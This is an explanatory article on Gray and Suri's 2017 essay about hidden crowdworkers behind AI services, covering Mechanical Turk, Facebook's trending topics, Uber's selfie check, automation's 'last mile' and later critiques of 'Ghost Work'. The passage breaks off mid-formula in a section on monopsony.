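# "The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain" by Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri (2017)

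## What is the essay, and what prompted it?

*The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* is an essay by Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri, two researchers at Microsoft, about the people who do part of the work in services sold as artificial intelligence. Harvard Business Review, a magazine for managers, published it in January 2017, and Gray (2017) announced it on the authors' website on January 9. Gray and Suri asked "just how artificial is Artificial Intelligence?" and answered that it is less artificial than the advertising suggests. The Social Media Collective, a research group to which Gray belonged, listed some examples in *Just how artificial is Artificial Intelligence?*, including Facebook's trending topics, Amazon orders placed through the voice assistant Alexa, and bots that reply to complaints. By the group's account, people at computer screens were paid to answer requests in all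 of these services. The curtain in the title comes from *The Wizard of Oz*, where the wizard turns out to be a man pulling levers behind a curtain.

This description of the essay's contents is based on announcements and summaries by Gray, Suri and others, not on the essay itself, so its wording may differ from the essay's.

### The authors

Gray studies how people use technology in everyday life. She trained in anthropology before taking a doctorate in communication, and her previous book, *Out in the Country*, looked at young gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in rural America and the internet's role in their lives. Suri is a computer scientist with a leaning towards economics who hired crowd workers before he began studying them. He was known for running behavioural experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could hire strangers for very small jobs, as Kingsley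 (2014) told a mailing list in *Siddharth Suri* when introducing the two.

Gray and Suri both worked for Microsoft Research, Gray in New England and Suri in New York, and they divided their joint project according to their training. In their slides, *Crowdwork* (Gray and Suri, 2016), Gray's question was what one can learn by talking to workers, and Suri's was what one can learn by using the software used to hire them.

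### Crowdwork, APIs and training data

Crowdwork is paid work that a company splits into small tasks and offers online to a large pool of people. Mechanical Turk was one of the largest crowdwork sites until Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* announced its permanent closure on 30 September 2026. A customer, called a requester, posted a task at a set price. Workers searched the listings, picked a task and did it, and were paid only if the requester accepted the result. According to Kaiser's Microsoft news item, *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results*, describing an image or marking the purchased items on a Walmart receipt paid three to five cents.

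The API made Mechanical Turk more than a notice board for odd jobs. An API (application programming interface) lets one program call on another; a weather app uses one to fetch the forecast. On Mechanical Turk, the call went to a person. If a program could not tell whether a photo showed a theme park, its programmer could have it send the photo out and get back an answer it could use directly, much as if another program had produced it. Amazon was open about this. It launched the site in 2005 under the tagline "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, and in 2026 was still offering it as "Human intelligence through an API".

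The requester had no way of knowing the worker's age or sex, or whether the worker was alone or had a friend looking on. The end customer sees only software, and the programmer who built it sees almost only software, so a description of the service can easily leave the worker out.

Some of these tasks went into making AI systems. An AI system learns from examples called training data, which people often label. Once it has learned from enough photos that somebody has marked "theme park" or "family", it can begin to label new photos by itself. A person may therefore supply examples before a system is ready, or settle the cases it cannot handle after it has gone on sale. Researchers call someone in either role a "human in the loop".

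### What the research had found by the end of 2016

The project began in July 2013. Over the next 21 months, Gray, Suri and their assistants compared four platforms. Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) were similar marketplaces for small tasks. LeadGenius found sales contacts for businesses, and Amara captioned and translated video.

Gray and Suri were studying UHRS, a platform that their own employer ran. This looks like a conflict of interest, though they do not seem to have softened their criticism of it. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Suri, Ali and colleagues placed UHRS next to Mechanical Turk at the "hands-off" end of their range, and wrote that such platforms remove almost everything from the work process except the labour and the payment.

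The paper's main finding, which the team had not set out to look for, was that crowd workers collaborate. In 118 interviews in India, workers described helping each other open accounts and collect their pay, sharing word of good tasks and honest requesters, and sometimes doing tasks together. Platform designers had assumed that the crowd was a mass of strangers, each working alone. One worker, a 22-year-old student in Kerala whom the paper calls Joseph, could not get an account because his identity papers carried an old address. He instead worked on the account of a man he had found on Facebook, who banked Amazon's paper cheques for him and kept 20%. Joseph's share came to about 20,000 rupees ($330) a month.

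Interviews can show that something happens but not how often, so the team also paid 25 cents to any Mechanical Turk worker who marked their location on a map and said how they had heard of the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through an online forum and 36.0% through searching the site itself. People are likely to share an easy, well-paid task, so the forum figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary work. In the team's survey, only about one in ten people said they typically asked a forum, a friend or a relative when they could not understand instructions.

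In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues went on to map who talked to whom on Mechanical Turk. The results were more mixed than the interviews alone would suggest. In an August 2016 talk, *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd*, the speaker reported that a large share of workers did appear to be independent, with a rich network among the rest.

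In their slides, Gray and Suri noted that crowdworkers lack advancement, benefits, recognition, colleagues, and any way of knowing an employer's reputation. They left open whether this was all bad, since women in India could do the work from home and Muslims could find work more easily online.

Most of what Gray and Suri had published was about a labour market and how people got by in it, and very little was about artificial intelligence. Gray and colleagues mentioned training data in passing, as a kind of task on which workers should not confer. Kaiser came closer to the essay in reporting Gray and Suri's view that new technology creates work as well as removing it, an early form of what they would call the paradox of automation's last mile.

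### The "taskified" job

Gray presented that study to newspaper readers in *Your job is about to get ‘taskified’*, a Los Angeles Times op-ed published on 10 January 2016, almost exactly a year before the essay. She argued that firms could now "taskify" almost any routine job by cutting it into pieces and posting them to the web instead of hiring somebody. She described people at keyboards who label photos, check web addresses and review posts flagged as "adult", and who thereby "make the Internet appear intelligent and functional". That phrase anticipates the later essay's argument. Her subject in the op-ed, however, was employment, and she told readers to forget "the rise of robots and the distant threat of automation".

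Most of the piece concerns Riyaz Khan, a 35-year-old from a small town in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had worked on Mechanical Turk for three years. On a good day he made $40 in ten hours, which Gray put at more than 100 times what neighbouring farmers earned. When he found more tasks than he could do, he brought in local people to work from his living room, and they called themselves Team Genius. Then Amazon began closing their accounts. It emailed Khan that he had violated the participation agreement, without specifying how, and that he forfeited any money left in his account. At the time, Amazon owed him for two months of completed tasks. He got automatic replies to his messages. Six months later his last payment arrived, again without explanation, but others in the team got nothing.

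Gray suspected that the workers knew which rules they had broken. She mentioned that workers in both India and the United States often broke rules by automating the acceptance of tasks and by transferring accounts to one another. Joseph's arrangement in Kerala shows how someone without a valid address could end up transferring an account. She objected that a platform's terms of service were standing in for labour law, and that they let the platform keep wages for work that requesters had already approved. When the Social Media Collective's *Your job is about to get “taskified”* (2016) reprinted the op-ed, she singled out the problem of getting paid when "no one's legally on the hook" for the last paycheck.

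One man's closed account doesn't show how common the problem was, and Gray gave no figure for it. She quoted the clause that let Amazon suspend a payment account "for any reason in our sole discretion", and described such terms as standard practice among crowdwork sites. She doubted that reclassifying crowdworkers as employees would be enough. She wanted health cover, paid leave and pensions that workers could carry from one job to the next, along with a basic income, and thought that companies and governments should underwrite the benefits.

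### Facebook's trending topics

Four months after the op-ed, hidden workers became front-page news for a different reason. In 2014 Facebook had added a list of trending topics to its site, which users could easily mistake for an automatic tally of what people were talking about. On 3 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists?*, based on interviews with five former "news curators" who had worked on the list. It reported that an algorithm ranked the topics that were drawing attention. A curator then worked out which news event each topic referred to, wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary, and chose a picture. Curators could also remove a topic. They were mostly young journalists, on contract through staffing firms, who worked in the basement of Facebook's New York office and were expected to produce about 20 posts a day.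 Managers told them not to name Facebook on their résumés. Almost all of the five had come to believe that their real purpose was to train the algorithm that would replace them.

Within a week, a second Gizmodo article shifted the story from working conditions to politics. A former contractor accused the team of keeping conservative news off the list, though the curators in the first article had said they saw no sign of anyone abusing the power to remove topics. The Republican senator John Thune wrote to demand an explanation. On 12 May the Guardian published leaked guidelines for the editors, and Facebook put out its own account within hours, as Fortune (2016) reported.

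*Information About Trending Topics*, which Osofsky wrote on behalf of the company, is the most useful document of the affair. He wrote that algorithms found the topics, and people then confirmed that each one belonged to a real news event, described it using facts that at least three media outlets had reported, put it in a category and in some cases raised its importance. They rejected about 40% of the queue as noise, such as "DVD" or "#weekend", words that many people happened to be using at once. By filtering the topics and writing the descriptions, the team did a large part of the work.

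Facebook responded to the charge of bias on 23 May, saying its own investigation had found that its editors approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly identical rates. It still changed its procedures, and Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016) lists clearer guidelines, more training and the end of a top-ten list of websites that editors had used to help pick stories.

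Gray's colleagues considered the bias a side issue. In the Social Media Collective's *Facebook Trending* (2016), Tarleton Gillespie wrote that the revelation was "that there's people in the algorithm at all", and that nobody should have been surprised. Software can count a surge of posts about Beyoncé, but it has much more trouble deciding whether posts about "Bey", "Lemonade" and "QueenB" belong to the same topic, whether an election story is one topic or four, and what to call a topic so that readers will understand it.

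On 26 August, Facebook instead announced in *Search FYI* that the feature would become more automated and that people would no longer write the descriptions, though some would still check the topics. According to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*, the company dismissed the entire editorial staff of 15 to 18 contractors the same day, telling them at 4 p.m. that they had to leave the building by 5. Engineers took over the checking. That weekend the list carried a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton.

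Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reported that people were still screening the topics and had, according to Facebook, mistaken the false story for a real one. Whether the software or the screeners were at fault, the list needed someone who could tell real news from false, and Facebook had just let go of the journalists. The Washington Post began recording the list every hour, and by October, Fortune reported, a page from a September 11 hoax site had also appeared there.

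The first example in the published summary of Gray and Suri's essay is trending topics, a slightly odd choice for a piece about crowdwork because the curators worked together in a company office rather than picking up tasks from an online marketplace. Gillespie had already grouped them with "clickworkers on Mechanical Turk" because technology companies kept both at arm's length on precarious terms, without the support that regular staff had, and presented their work as an algorithm's.

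## What does the essay claim, and what did it ask of companies?

"The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain" argues that companies advertise a task as the work of AI, but their software passes part of it to paid people, who, according to the Social Media Collective, "follow through when the AI falls short". Gray and Suri predicted that this mixture of software and people would last, because automation has been creating tasks for people since the invention of the machine lathe.

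Facebook had confirmed that people helped run its trending topics. The published summary of the Harvard Business Review essay gives no figures for the other examples, Alexa orders and customer-service bots, so a reader can't tell whether a person handled one request in ten or one in ten thousand.

The prediction is based on history, and *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a companion to their later book, gives a better example than the lathe. In the late 1800s, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make shirt flourishes by hand because the work was too delicate for the factory's machines. This shows that automation can leave tasks for people, but it gives little idea of how many such tasks to expect or how long each will last.

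The comparison with the Wizard of Oz overstates the case, since the wizard has no magic at all, whereas in most of the services Gray and Suri had in mind, software does part of the work and people do the rest. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), which briefly summarizes the essay, describes people both smoothing over the faults of a system that doesn't work as intended and standing in for one that doesn't exist. A company with no working AI is deceiving its customers about the product, but the essay is mainly about companies whose AI works most of the time and that leave out the human work.

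### Training a system and rescuing it

In *Ghost Work*, the book that grew out of the same research, Gray and Suri (2019) illustrate the training stage with a search for "camelback couch", a sofa with a curved back. The search engine compares the shapes in a new picture with those in at least a few hundred pictures that people have already labelled. Justin, a stay-at-home father of two, did some of this labelling. His task description was no more than two sentences long, and he didn't know what a camelback couch was, so he spent a long time looking it up on Google.

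Once a service is running, the work becomes urgent. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, the Republican candidate Mitt Romney used the phrase "binders full of women", which quickly rose up Twitter's trending topics. Software couldn't reliably tell whether the cause was a hack, a glitch or many real users, so Twitter needed people to find out immediately.

Computer scientists expected these kinds of work to have different futures. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016), notes for a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NIPS, describes labelling as work in which the crowd provides data and the ultimate goal is to take people out of the loop. The notes treat "hybrid intelligence systems", in which people and software keep working together, as a separate category. In practice the two overlap, because an answer that a person gives when the software fails can also be an example for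 the software to learn from. Gray and Suri mention the spike in searches after a natural disaster. People help the search engine interpret the new terms, the software learns from their answers, and soon it can handle searches about that disaster without them.

### The Uber identity check

The book, which Gray and Suri published two years after the essay, also describes a live rescue in detail. The rescue involves a security check that Uber began rolling out across the United States in September 2016. Sullivan (2016), writing for Uber in *Selfies and Security*, explained that the app periodically asks drivers to take a selfie before they accept rides. Software compares the selfie with the photo on file. If the two don't match, Uber blocks the account "while we look into the situation".

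Gray and Suri imagine an Uber driver in Chicago, Sam, who has shaved off his beard for his girlfriend's birthday. His selfie no longer matches his photo, so Uber's software suspends his account without his knowledge while he is on his way to pick up a passenger, Emily. Uber sends the two photos to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork platform, where Ayesha, a woman in Hyderabad, accepts the task at her kitchen table. She sees the photos side by side at thumbnail size, with a timer running in the corner. If she is too slow, she earns nothing. She recognises the brown eyes and dimples and clicks "okay", and Sam's account is restored as he pulls up at the kerb.

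Uber pays another person to review Ayesha's answer. If the answer doesn't meet a preset standard, Ayesha loses her fee and has no real way to complain. Emily and Sam never learn that she exists.

Gray and Suri acknowledged that they never saw this particular work. They reconstructed the scene from the time they had spent with Ayesha and workers like her. They estimated that such checks occurred in one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 times a day.

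Uber and Microsoft, which supplied the face-matching software, mentioned far fewer people in their accounts. In *Engineering Safety with Uber's Real-Time ID Check*, Sachdeva, Kovalev and Bajaj (2017) wrote that Uber picks drivers at random. The software first looks for a face in the selfie, then scores how confident it is that the face belongs to the driver. If the photos don't match and the driver is wearing glasses, the app asks for another selfie without them. Well over 99% of drivers had passed. They mention that Uber investigates mismatches, but not who does it. In *How Uber is using driver selfies to enhance security* (2016), Microsoft promised a result in milliseconds and said the software could cope with a driver's new beard. Gray and Suri, who were working for Microsoft at the time, describe the software failing because a driver no longer has his beard.

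Later reports support the claim that people help carry out the check. In 2021, British drivers were complaining that Uber's software misread darker faces. Biometric Update's *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system* reports Uber's reply that disputed matches often went to a panel of three people, and that it never removed a driver without at least two manual reviews. This evidence covers only Britain, several years after the essay, and Uber's reply did not mention crowd workers. James Farrer, who campaigned for the drivers, said "it takes a brave human being to override the machine," so he doubted that the reviews did much good.

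Sam also had a real counterpart. Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing* retells the account of a British worker whose selfie failed verification after he shaved off his beard for a job interview. A message gave him 24 hours to provide details of the person standing in for him or lose his job. If a person had reviewed his photos by then, the review had not prevented this warning.

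The one-in-100 figure is harder to support because drivers don't take a selfie before every pickup. If they took one before every tenth pickup, one selfie in ten would have to go to a person to match Gray and Suri's rate. That seems high for software that passed nearly everyone, although Uber's 99% may include drivers whom a person had cleared.

If 13,000 daily checks are 1% of pickups, there are 1.3 million pickups a day. But West (2019), in *Uber Delivers U.S. Safety Report*, put Uber's American trips at nearly four million a day, about three times as many. Gray and Suri may have used an older count. Their numbers are an unreliable guide to how many people Uber relied on, but they are good enough to work out what the essay's prediction would require.

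### Does automation keep creating work for people?

Gray and Suri use "last mile" to mean the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the phrase to delivery companies, for which the final stretch to the customer's door takes the most labour. The "paradox of automation's last mile" is the claim that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans".

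For a single service, the amount of human work depends on just two things:

human checks = pickups × share of pickups that need a person

Using Gray and Suri's numbers, if one in 100 of Uber's 1.3 million daily pickups needs a person, people do 13,000 checks a day. Suppose the software improves until only one pickup in 200 needs a person, while Uber's business doubles to 2.6 million pickups a day. People still do 13,000 checks. If business stays at 1.3 million, they do 6,500, half as many. Most people expect automation to reduce human work like this, so the second case is not a paradox.

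Uber's actual growth falls between the two. Phillips (2019), reporting on the company's safety data for Fox News, gave 1 billion American trips in 2017 and 1.3 billion in 2018. At one check per 100 trips, people would have done 10 million checks in 2017. To keep the total at 10 million in 2018, the rate could have fallen only to one in 130. Had it fallen to one in 200, people would have done 6.5 million checks, 35% fewer, despite 30% more trips. Rapid growth can therefore offset a modest improvement in the software but not a large one.

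Growth also eventually runs out. People want only so many rides, while the share of rides that need a person can keep falling towards zero. In the long run, the paradox therefore depends on new uses for AI. Gray had already made this point in the Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015), where she wrote that each time engineers solve a hard problem, "we see another social need or desire that we want to address through automation". For example, social media companies needed a great deal of content moderation only after the web had become popular, and their software wasn't good enough to do it.

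But a new use creates work for people only if software can't do that work from the start. In 2015 Gray thought the hardest problems in automation were at least several decades from a solution, which would leave plenty for people to do. If systems that have learned one job can take on the next without much help, human work could shrink even as new uses multiply. Cheap labour could slow that decline, since a company that can buy a person's judgment for a few cents may not pay engineers to automate it.

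So "always" is too strong. The paradox describes a tendency, which holds while demand or new uses grow fast enough to offset improvements in software. Gray and Suri are more careful elsewhere in the same introduction, writing that we can't be sure anyone will ever complete the last mile.

Even a steady total would not help some workers much. Gray expected the "rapid creation and destruction of labor markets for new types of tasks", with people continually losing tasks as engineers automated them. Ayesha might get good at comparing faces and then find that the next batch of work is in a language she doesn't read.

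### What Gray and Suri wanted from companies

The clearest demand in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary is that companies be transparent about their labour practices, so that consumers can judge whether they are fair and spend their money and attention accordingly. The institute mixed its staff's own views into its summaries, so this "strong call" may be partly theirs. But Gray and Suri held a similar view by 2019, when they asked in their book for "truth in advertising" wherever a service relies on people. They compared this to holding companies accountable for how workers make our food and clothes.

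In its summary, the institute criticizes companies for giving these workers little training or guidance, even for moderating disturbing content, and for rarely paying them fairly. A manager who wanted to fix these problems would have to work out most of the details alone.

Openness would be the easiest part. Uber could tell Sam that a contractor will compare his two photos, which he might want to know out of concern for his own privacy and for Ayesha's wages. Facebook had come fairly close to this openness when it described its trending-topics team. To judge whether the labour was fair, a customer would also need to know what the workers earned and how often they went unpaid.

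It is much less clear what fair pay would be. Gray and Suri report that only 4% of workers on Mechanical Turk earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. At five cents a task, a worker has to finish 145 tasks an hour to reach that wage, or about one every 25 seconds, with no time for finding the next task or looking up an unfamiliar term such as "camelback couch". A company that wanted to pay by the hour would have to time the work, including the searching and reading, and set its prices to match. It would also need a way for workers to challenge a rejection. In a 2016 national survey that Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center, 30% of gig workers said they had gone unpaid for a piece of work at least once.

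For something like the Uber check, this needn't cost much. If Ayesha's task takes 30 seconds, paying her $7.25 an hour comes to about six cents a check. At 13,000 checks a day, Uber would pay about $785, or under $1,600 if it also paid for an equal amount of waiting time. A company that needs millions of labelled pictures would notice the difference more.

An American minimum wage may also be the wrong standard. Gray and Suri describe Joan, who labels pictures that social media users have reported as offensive and makes roughly $40 in a ten-hour day. That is a little over half the minimum wage in Houston, where she lives. On his $40 days in Andhra Pradesh, Riyaz Khan earned far more than his neighbours. A company that promises "fair pay" has to decide whether it means the same pay for the same task or a decent living where the worker lives, and the summary includes no guidance on this choice.

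Better training and guidance would benefit customers as well as workers. Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore with a degree in electrical engineering, checked phrases for adult content on Microsoft's platform, UHRS. She asked her teenage sons about the ones she didn't know, and together they decided that a sentence containing "chick flick" was harmless. They were right, but a worker without that help might have decided otherwise. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that poor training leads platforms to enforce their rules unevenly, which often harms people who are already marginalised. A company could reduce the problem by giving workers examples of borderline cases, paying them for practice and having someone available to answer questions.

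LeadGenius, one of the four platforms in Gray and Suri's study, shows that a business can do much of this. According to Gray and Suri, it set a minimum wage and regular hours, gave workers mentors and promoted some of them to full-time jobs. After a 90-day trial, it expected them in return to log in and stay in touch with their teams for at least 20 hours a week. That doesn't suit everyone who chose crowdwork for its flexibility. Lalitha, who worked for LeadGenius in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion because it meant working nights and weekends, when she wanted to be with her children.

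It is also unclear which company should do all this. Uber buys the check, CrowdFlower finds the worker, and Kala's work for Microsoft went through an outsourcing firm. Each company can reasonably say that another sets the terms. Gray and Suri discussed legal responsibility more fully in their book.

The summary doesn't specify how much human help a company would have to disclose, either. A customer whose complaint goes to a person instead of a bot would probably like to know. Whether Uber should tell every passenger about a check that affects one pickup in 100 is less clear. And if labelling training data counts as human help, nearly every AI product would need the same notice, and buyers would learn very little from it about whether a particular company treats its workers well.

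## How did the essay frame the debate before Ghost Work?

Others had pointed out before Gray and Suri that people were doing supposedly automatic work. In 2008 Spinvox, a company that turned voicemails into text messages, faced accusations that it relied on people in overseas call centres. In 2016 Bloomberg described workers who spent 12 hours a day pretending to be chatbots for scheduling services such as X.ai and Clara. Fudzilla's *It is easier to turn humans into robots*, which mentions both cases, adds that the chatbot job was so dull that workers looked forward to bots replacing them.

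Those stories were about particular companies with something to hide. Gray and Suri argued that the arrangement was ordinary and that better software would not end it.

### Heteromation

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who both study computing and society, had already named something similar. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), they argued that older automation tried to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, while newer systems push critical tasks back onto their users, an approach they called "heteromation". They summarized the idea in May 2017 and published a book about it that year, within a few months of the essay.

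Nardi and Ekbia's summary in *Automation and Heteromation* covers Mechanical Turk workers, whose pay they put at about $2 an hour, along with shoppers who scan their own groceries, customers who write Yelp reviews and people who play computer games. All of them do something of economic value for a company for little or no money.

Nardi and Ekbia's subject is much wider than the essay's. It includes shoppers at self-service tills, who already know they are doing the work, so the openness that Gray and Suri wanted would change nothing for them. Nardi and Ekbia objected that companies had found free or very cheap labour and owed the labourers nothing, and they asked whether people whose work supports a company should have a say in running it. They agreed with Gray and Suri that the contest between AI and people was a "false battle", because people were already working alongside the machines.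 Their summary doesn't mention Gray and Suri, and their term, "heteromation", is older than the essay.

### "Pseudo-AI"

In July 2018 the journalist Olivia Solon wrote a Guardian article about "pseudo-AI", her name for products sold as AI in which people quietly do much of the work. The Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'* quotes one of her interviewees, the software executive Gregory Koberger, who said that hiring people lets a start-up launch a service before solving the hard technical problems. He called this "prototyping the AI with human beings" and said it obviously wouldn't scale.

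So Koberger's people are a stopgap until the real software arrives or the company runs out of money. Gray and Suri expected people to remain even after the software worked.

In an excerpt on e-flux, Solon also describes workers who had no part in any pretence. At a company called Scale, they label cars, pedestrians and cyclists in camera images so that self-driving software can learn to recognise them. Other companies, she wrote, "fake it until they make it" and tell investors and users that they have already built the AI. The label "pseudo-AI" doesn't separate these two practices very well. IAPP's *The ethical and legal ramifications of using pseudo-AI*, written for privacy professionals, applies it both to people doing a job that future software is meant to do and to people helping unfinished software.

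It is better to ask separately how much the software does and what the company tells its customers. If software arranges 95 out of 100 meetings and a person arranges the other five, the service combines the two and isn't fake. But if the company promises that no person will ever read a customer's email, that promise is false however good the software is. A company could even have its staff arrange all 100 meetings without deceiving anyone, as long as it told its customers.

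Facebook's assistant M combined software with human staff. The Next Web (2018) reported that the staff supervised the software and stepped in when it went wrong, while Facebook tested M with a limited number of people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Facebook shut M down in 2018 without saying whether the service could have worked without the staff. If it couldn't, offering M to two billion users would have meant hiring a huge number of people. The paradox of automation's last mile leaves out the possibility that a company will drop a service rather than finish automating it or keep paying people.

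Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) later sorted the workers by role into trainers, verifiers and imitators of AI. A company can mislead people about training as well as imitation. Engineers at Edison Software went through the emails of hundreds of users, with the identities removed, to improve a feature that suggested replies. According to Fudzilla, the company's privacy policy didn't mention that people would see the emails.

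### Who responded to the essay?

Few responses to the essay are documented. *When AI algorithms fail, who you gonna call?* (2017), on the technology site Diginomica, appeared on 13 January, four days after Gray's announcement, and introduced the researchers as "well credentialed". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary followed in October 2020, more than a year after the book came out. There is no known link between the essay and Solon's article. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) drew a lesson from Solon that had little to do with labour, namely that revelations about underpaid people behind AI could disillusion investors and help bring on an "AI winter", a period when funding for the technology dries up.

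The essay connects most clearly to Gray and Suri's next work, the book *Ghost Work*, which takes up the same argument at length. The book's website keeps the announcement of the Harvard Business Review essay in its archive.

### What the book added

*Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass* came out in 2019. Its first part is called "The Paradox of Automation's Last Mile", and the other two are mostly about the workers. Gray and Suri drew on a five-year study with more than 200 interviews, tens of thousands of survey responses and dozens of behavioural experiments. The workers they studied lived in India and the United States and used the same four platforms as the workers in the team's earlier papers.

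The title *Ghost Work* gave the subject a name, but not a very stable meaning. In the reader's guide, Gray and Suri define ghost work as labour conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue" what people contribute. By that definition, a well-run platform doesn't produce ghost work. Yet in the book they call all four of their cases "ghost work platforms", including Amara, the captioning service they hold up as a model of treating workers decently.

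Gray and Suri found that a small core of people did most of the work. At Amara, 10 to 20% of affiliated workers did 80 to 90% of it. They call these people "always-on", and distinguish them from "regulars", who fit in a few hours when they can, and "experimentalists", who try a platform and soon leave. Justin, who labelled the camelback couches, was an experimentalist. He lasted no more than a month on Mechanical Turk and called it "exploitative".

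For a chapter on why workers stay, Gray and Suri combined the interviews with 1,729 surveys. Depending on the platform, 46% to 71% of workers gave money as their main reason. The rest mostly wanted to learn something, use their free time or be their own boss. Asra, a doctor's wife in Hyderabad with the equivalent of a master's degree in engineering, answered "Money" and then chanted the word. But she had a housekeeper and a comfortable home, and she went on to describe being able to buy presents for her family and "work, like other people". Carmela, a choreographer in Chicago, could earn more in less time by promoting products at corporate events, but she captioned videos for Amara because she could do it while travelling.

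The word "underclass" in the subtitle of *Ghost Work* doesn't neatly describe these workers. Gray and Suri acknowledge this, and also point out that many people took the work because the other jobs near them were bad.

### How good are the numbers?

Three of the book's figures have travelled further than its interviews, and each describes a different group of people.

The figure of 4% of Mechanical Turk workers earning more than $7.25 an hour probably comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* by Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017). They used records from a browser add-on that workers had chosen to install, covering 2,676 people and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. They timed each task from acceptance to submission and tried several ways of handling overlapping tasks and gaps between tasks. Median pay was roughly $2 an hour with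 each method. Only 111 workers, or 4.2%, averaged more than the federal minimum wage.

The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks, doing tasks that requesters then rejected, and starting tasks that they never submitted. When Hara and colleagues excluded this time, the median hourly wage rose to $3.18.

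In their guide, Gray and Suri put the success of this 4% down to skill, practice and luck. Luck may matter more than practice, since half of the 111 high earners had done 12 tasks or fewer, while the median worker in the whole sample had done about 128. The data come from workers who installed a tool to track their wages, and they may not be typical, but this is still much better evidence than asking workers what they think they earn.

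The figure of 30% who had gone unpaid comes from the Pew survey. Pew's report, *Gig Work, Online Selling and Home Sharing* (Smith, 2016), gives it as 29% of everyone who had found work through a website or app in the previous year, including people who drove passengers, delivered shopping and cleaned houses. The reader's guide calls this group "gig workers" in one place and "those doing ghost work" in another. Only "gig workers" is right, and we can't tell from the survey whether people labelling images went unpaid more or less often than drivers.

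The estimate that around 20 million Americans do ghost work is the weakest of the three numbers, and it is based on the same survey. Smith found that 8% of adults had earned money through a work platform of any kind, and 8% of about 250 million adults is 20 million. But only 5%, or 12.5 million, had done online tasks. Even this group includes people who took surveys, wrote code or did IT work, and it counts someone who did one task the same as Joan, who works ten-hour days.

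Gray and Suri admit that "there is no corroborating tally", and they cite much lower estimates of the gig economy, including one of 1.25 to 2.5 million people that rests mainly on Uber drivers. In their reader's guide, they acknowledge that Pew counted tasks "either offline or on", and they misstate 8% of adults as "approximately 12 out of every 100". Nobody had counted the Americans doing hidden work for AI systems, who could have been a small fraction of 20 million.

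### The proposals and their critics

Gray and Suri appealed mainly to companies and their customers in the essay, but in *Ghost Work* they also wanted changes in the law. They proposed a safety net that doesn't depend on where or for how many hours a person works, much as Gray had done in her 2016 op-ed. They wanted penalties for employers who misclassify workers, pay them late or don't pay them at all, and they wanted workers to control their own reputations and take them between platforms.

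This last idea would matter a lot to someone like Riyaz Khan. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could restrict a task to workers whose past approval rate was above, say, 95%. A worker who loses his account loses any money he is owed and the record that gets him better tasks. With a portable record he could start again elsewhere, although a bad or unfair rating would presumably follow him too.

In *Ghosts in the Shell*, a review for the law journal Jotwell, Bodie (2019) admired the fieldwork in *Ghost Work* but was frustrated by its treatment of the law. Gray and Suri wanted a new definition of employment but said little about it except that it shouldn't revolve around full-time work. Bodie suggested they could have started from the US minimum-wage statute, which already uses the broad phrase "suffer or permit to work". *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) also criticises *Ghost Work* for stopping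 too soon. It urges researchers to go beyond documenting hidden work and analyse how companies profit from it, which is close to what Ekbia and Nardi had wanted.

The software engineer Jonathan Bartlett objected on economic grounds in Mind Matters' *Book Review*, arguing that the reforms would hurt the workers. He wrote that an employer owes employees protections because it controls their workplace and hours, while a requester controls neither. He also argued that making it easier to join a platform would increase the competition that workers already complain about, and that this kind of work would disappear if platforms couldn't cheaply keep out fraudsters. He agreed with Gray and Suri that workers need to be able to appeal to a person with authority.

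Unlike Bartlett, Stanton and Thomas (2025) offered data in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* They studied about 170,000 job openings on a freelance platform between 2008 and 2010, and checked some of their results with a survey of 113 workers in 2023. They estimated that a hired worker earned $1.97 an hour more than the least they would have accepted, while the buyer gained $2.27. Using their model, they predicted that if buyers had to pay an extra 10% in tax, they would post fewer jobs and fill fewer of those they posted. They also predicted that workers as a group would be worse off even if they received the tax revenue, because they would lose more from the reduction in jobs than they gained from the payments.

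Freelancers on that platform set their own hourly rate, and those hired billed about 71 hours on average. On Mechanical Turk the requester set the price, often for a minute's work, and this is the best reply to the objection. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured how strongly workers there responded to pay. A large set of real tasks and five experiments that randomly varied pay both gave an elasticity of about 0.1. A requester who cut pay by 10% would therefore lose only about 1% of the labour on offer, whereas in a competitive market nearly everyone would leave for a better-paying task.

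Economists call this kind of power over wages monopsony. In the textbook model, a requester who wants the largest possible profit pays

pay = value of the task × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

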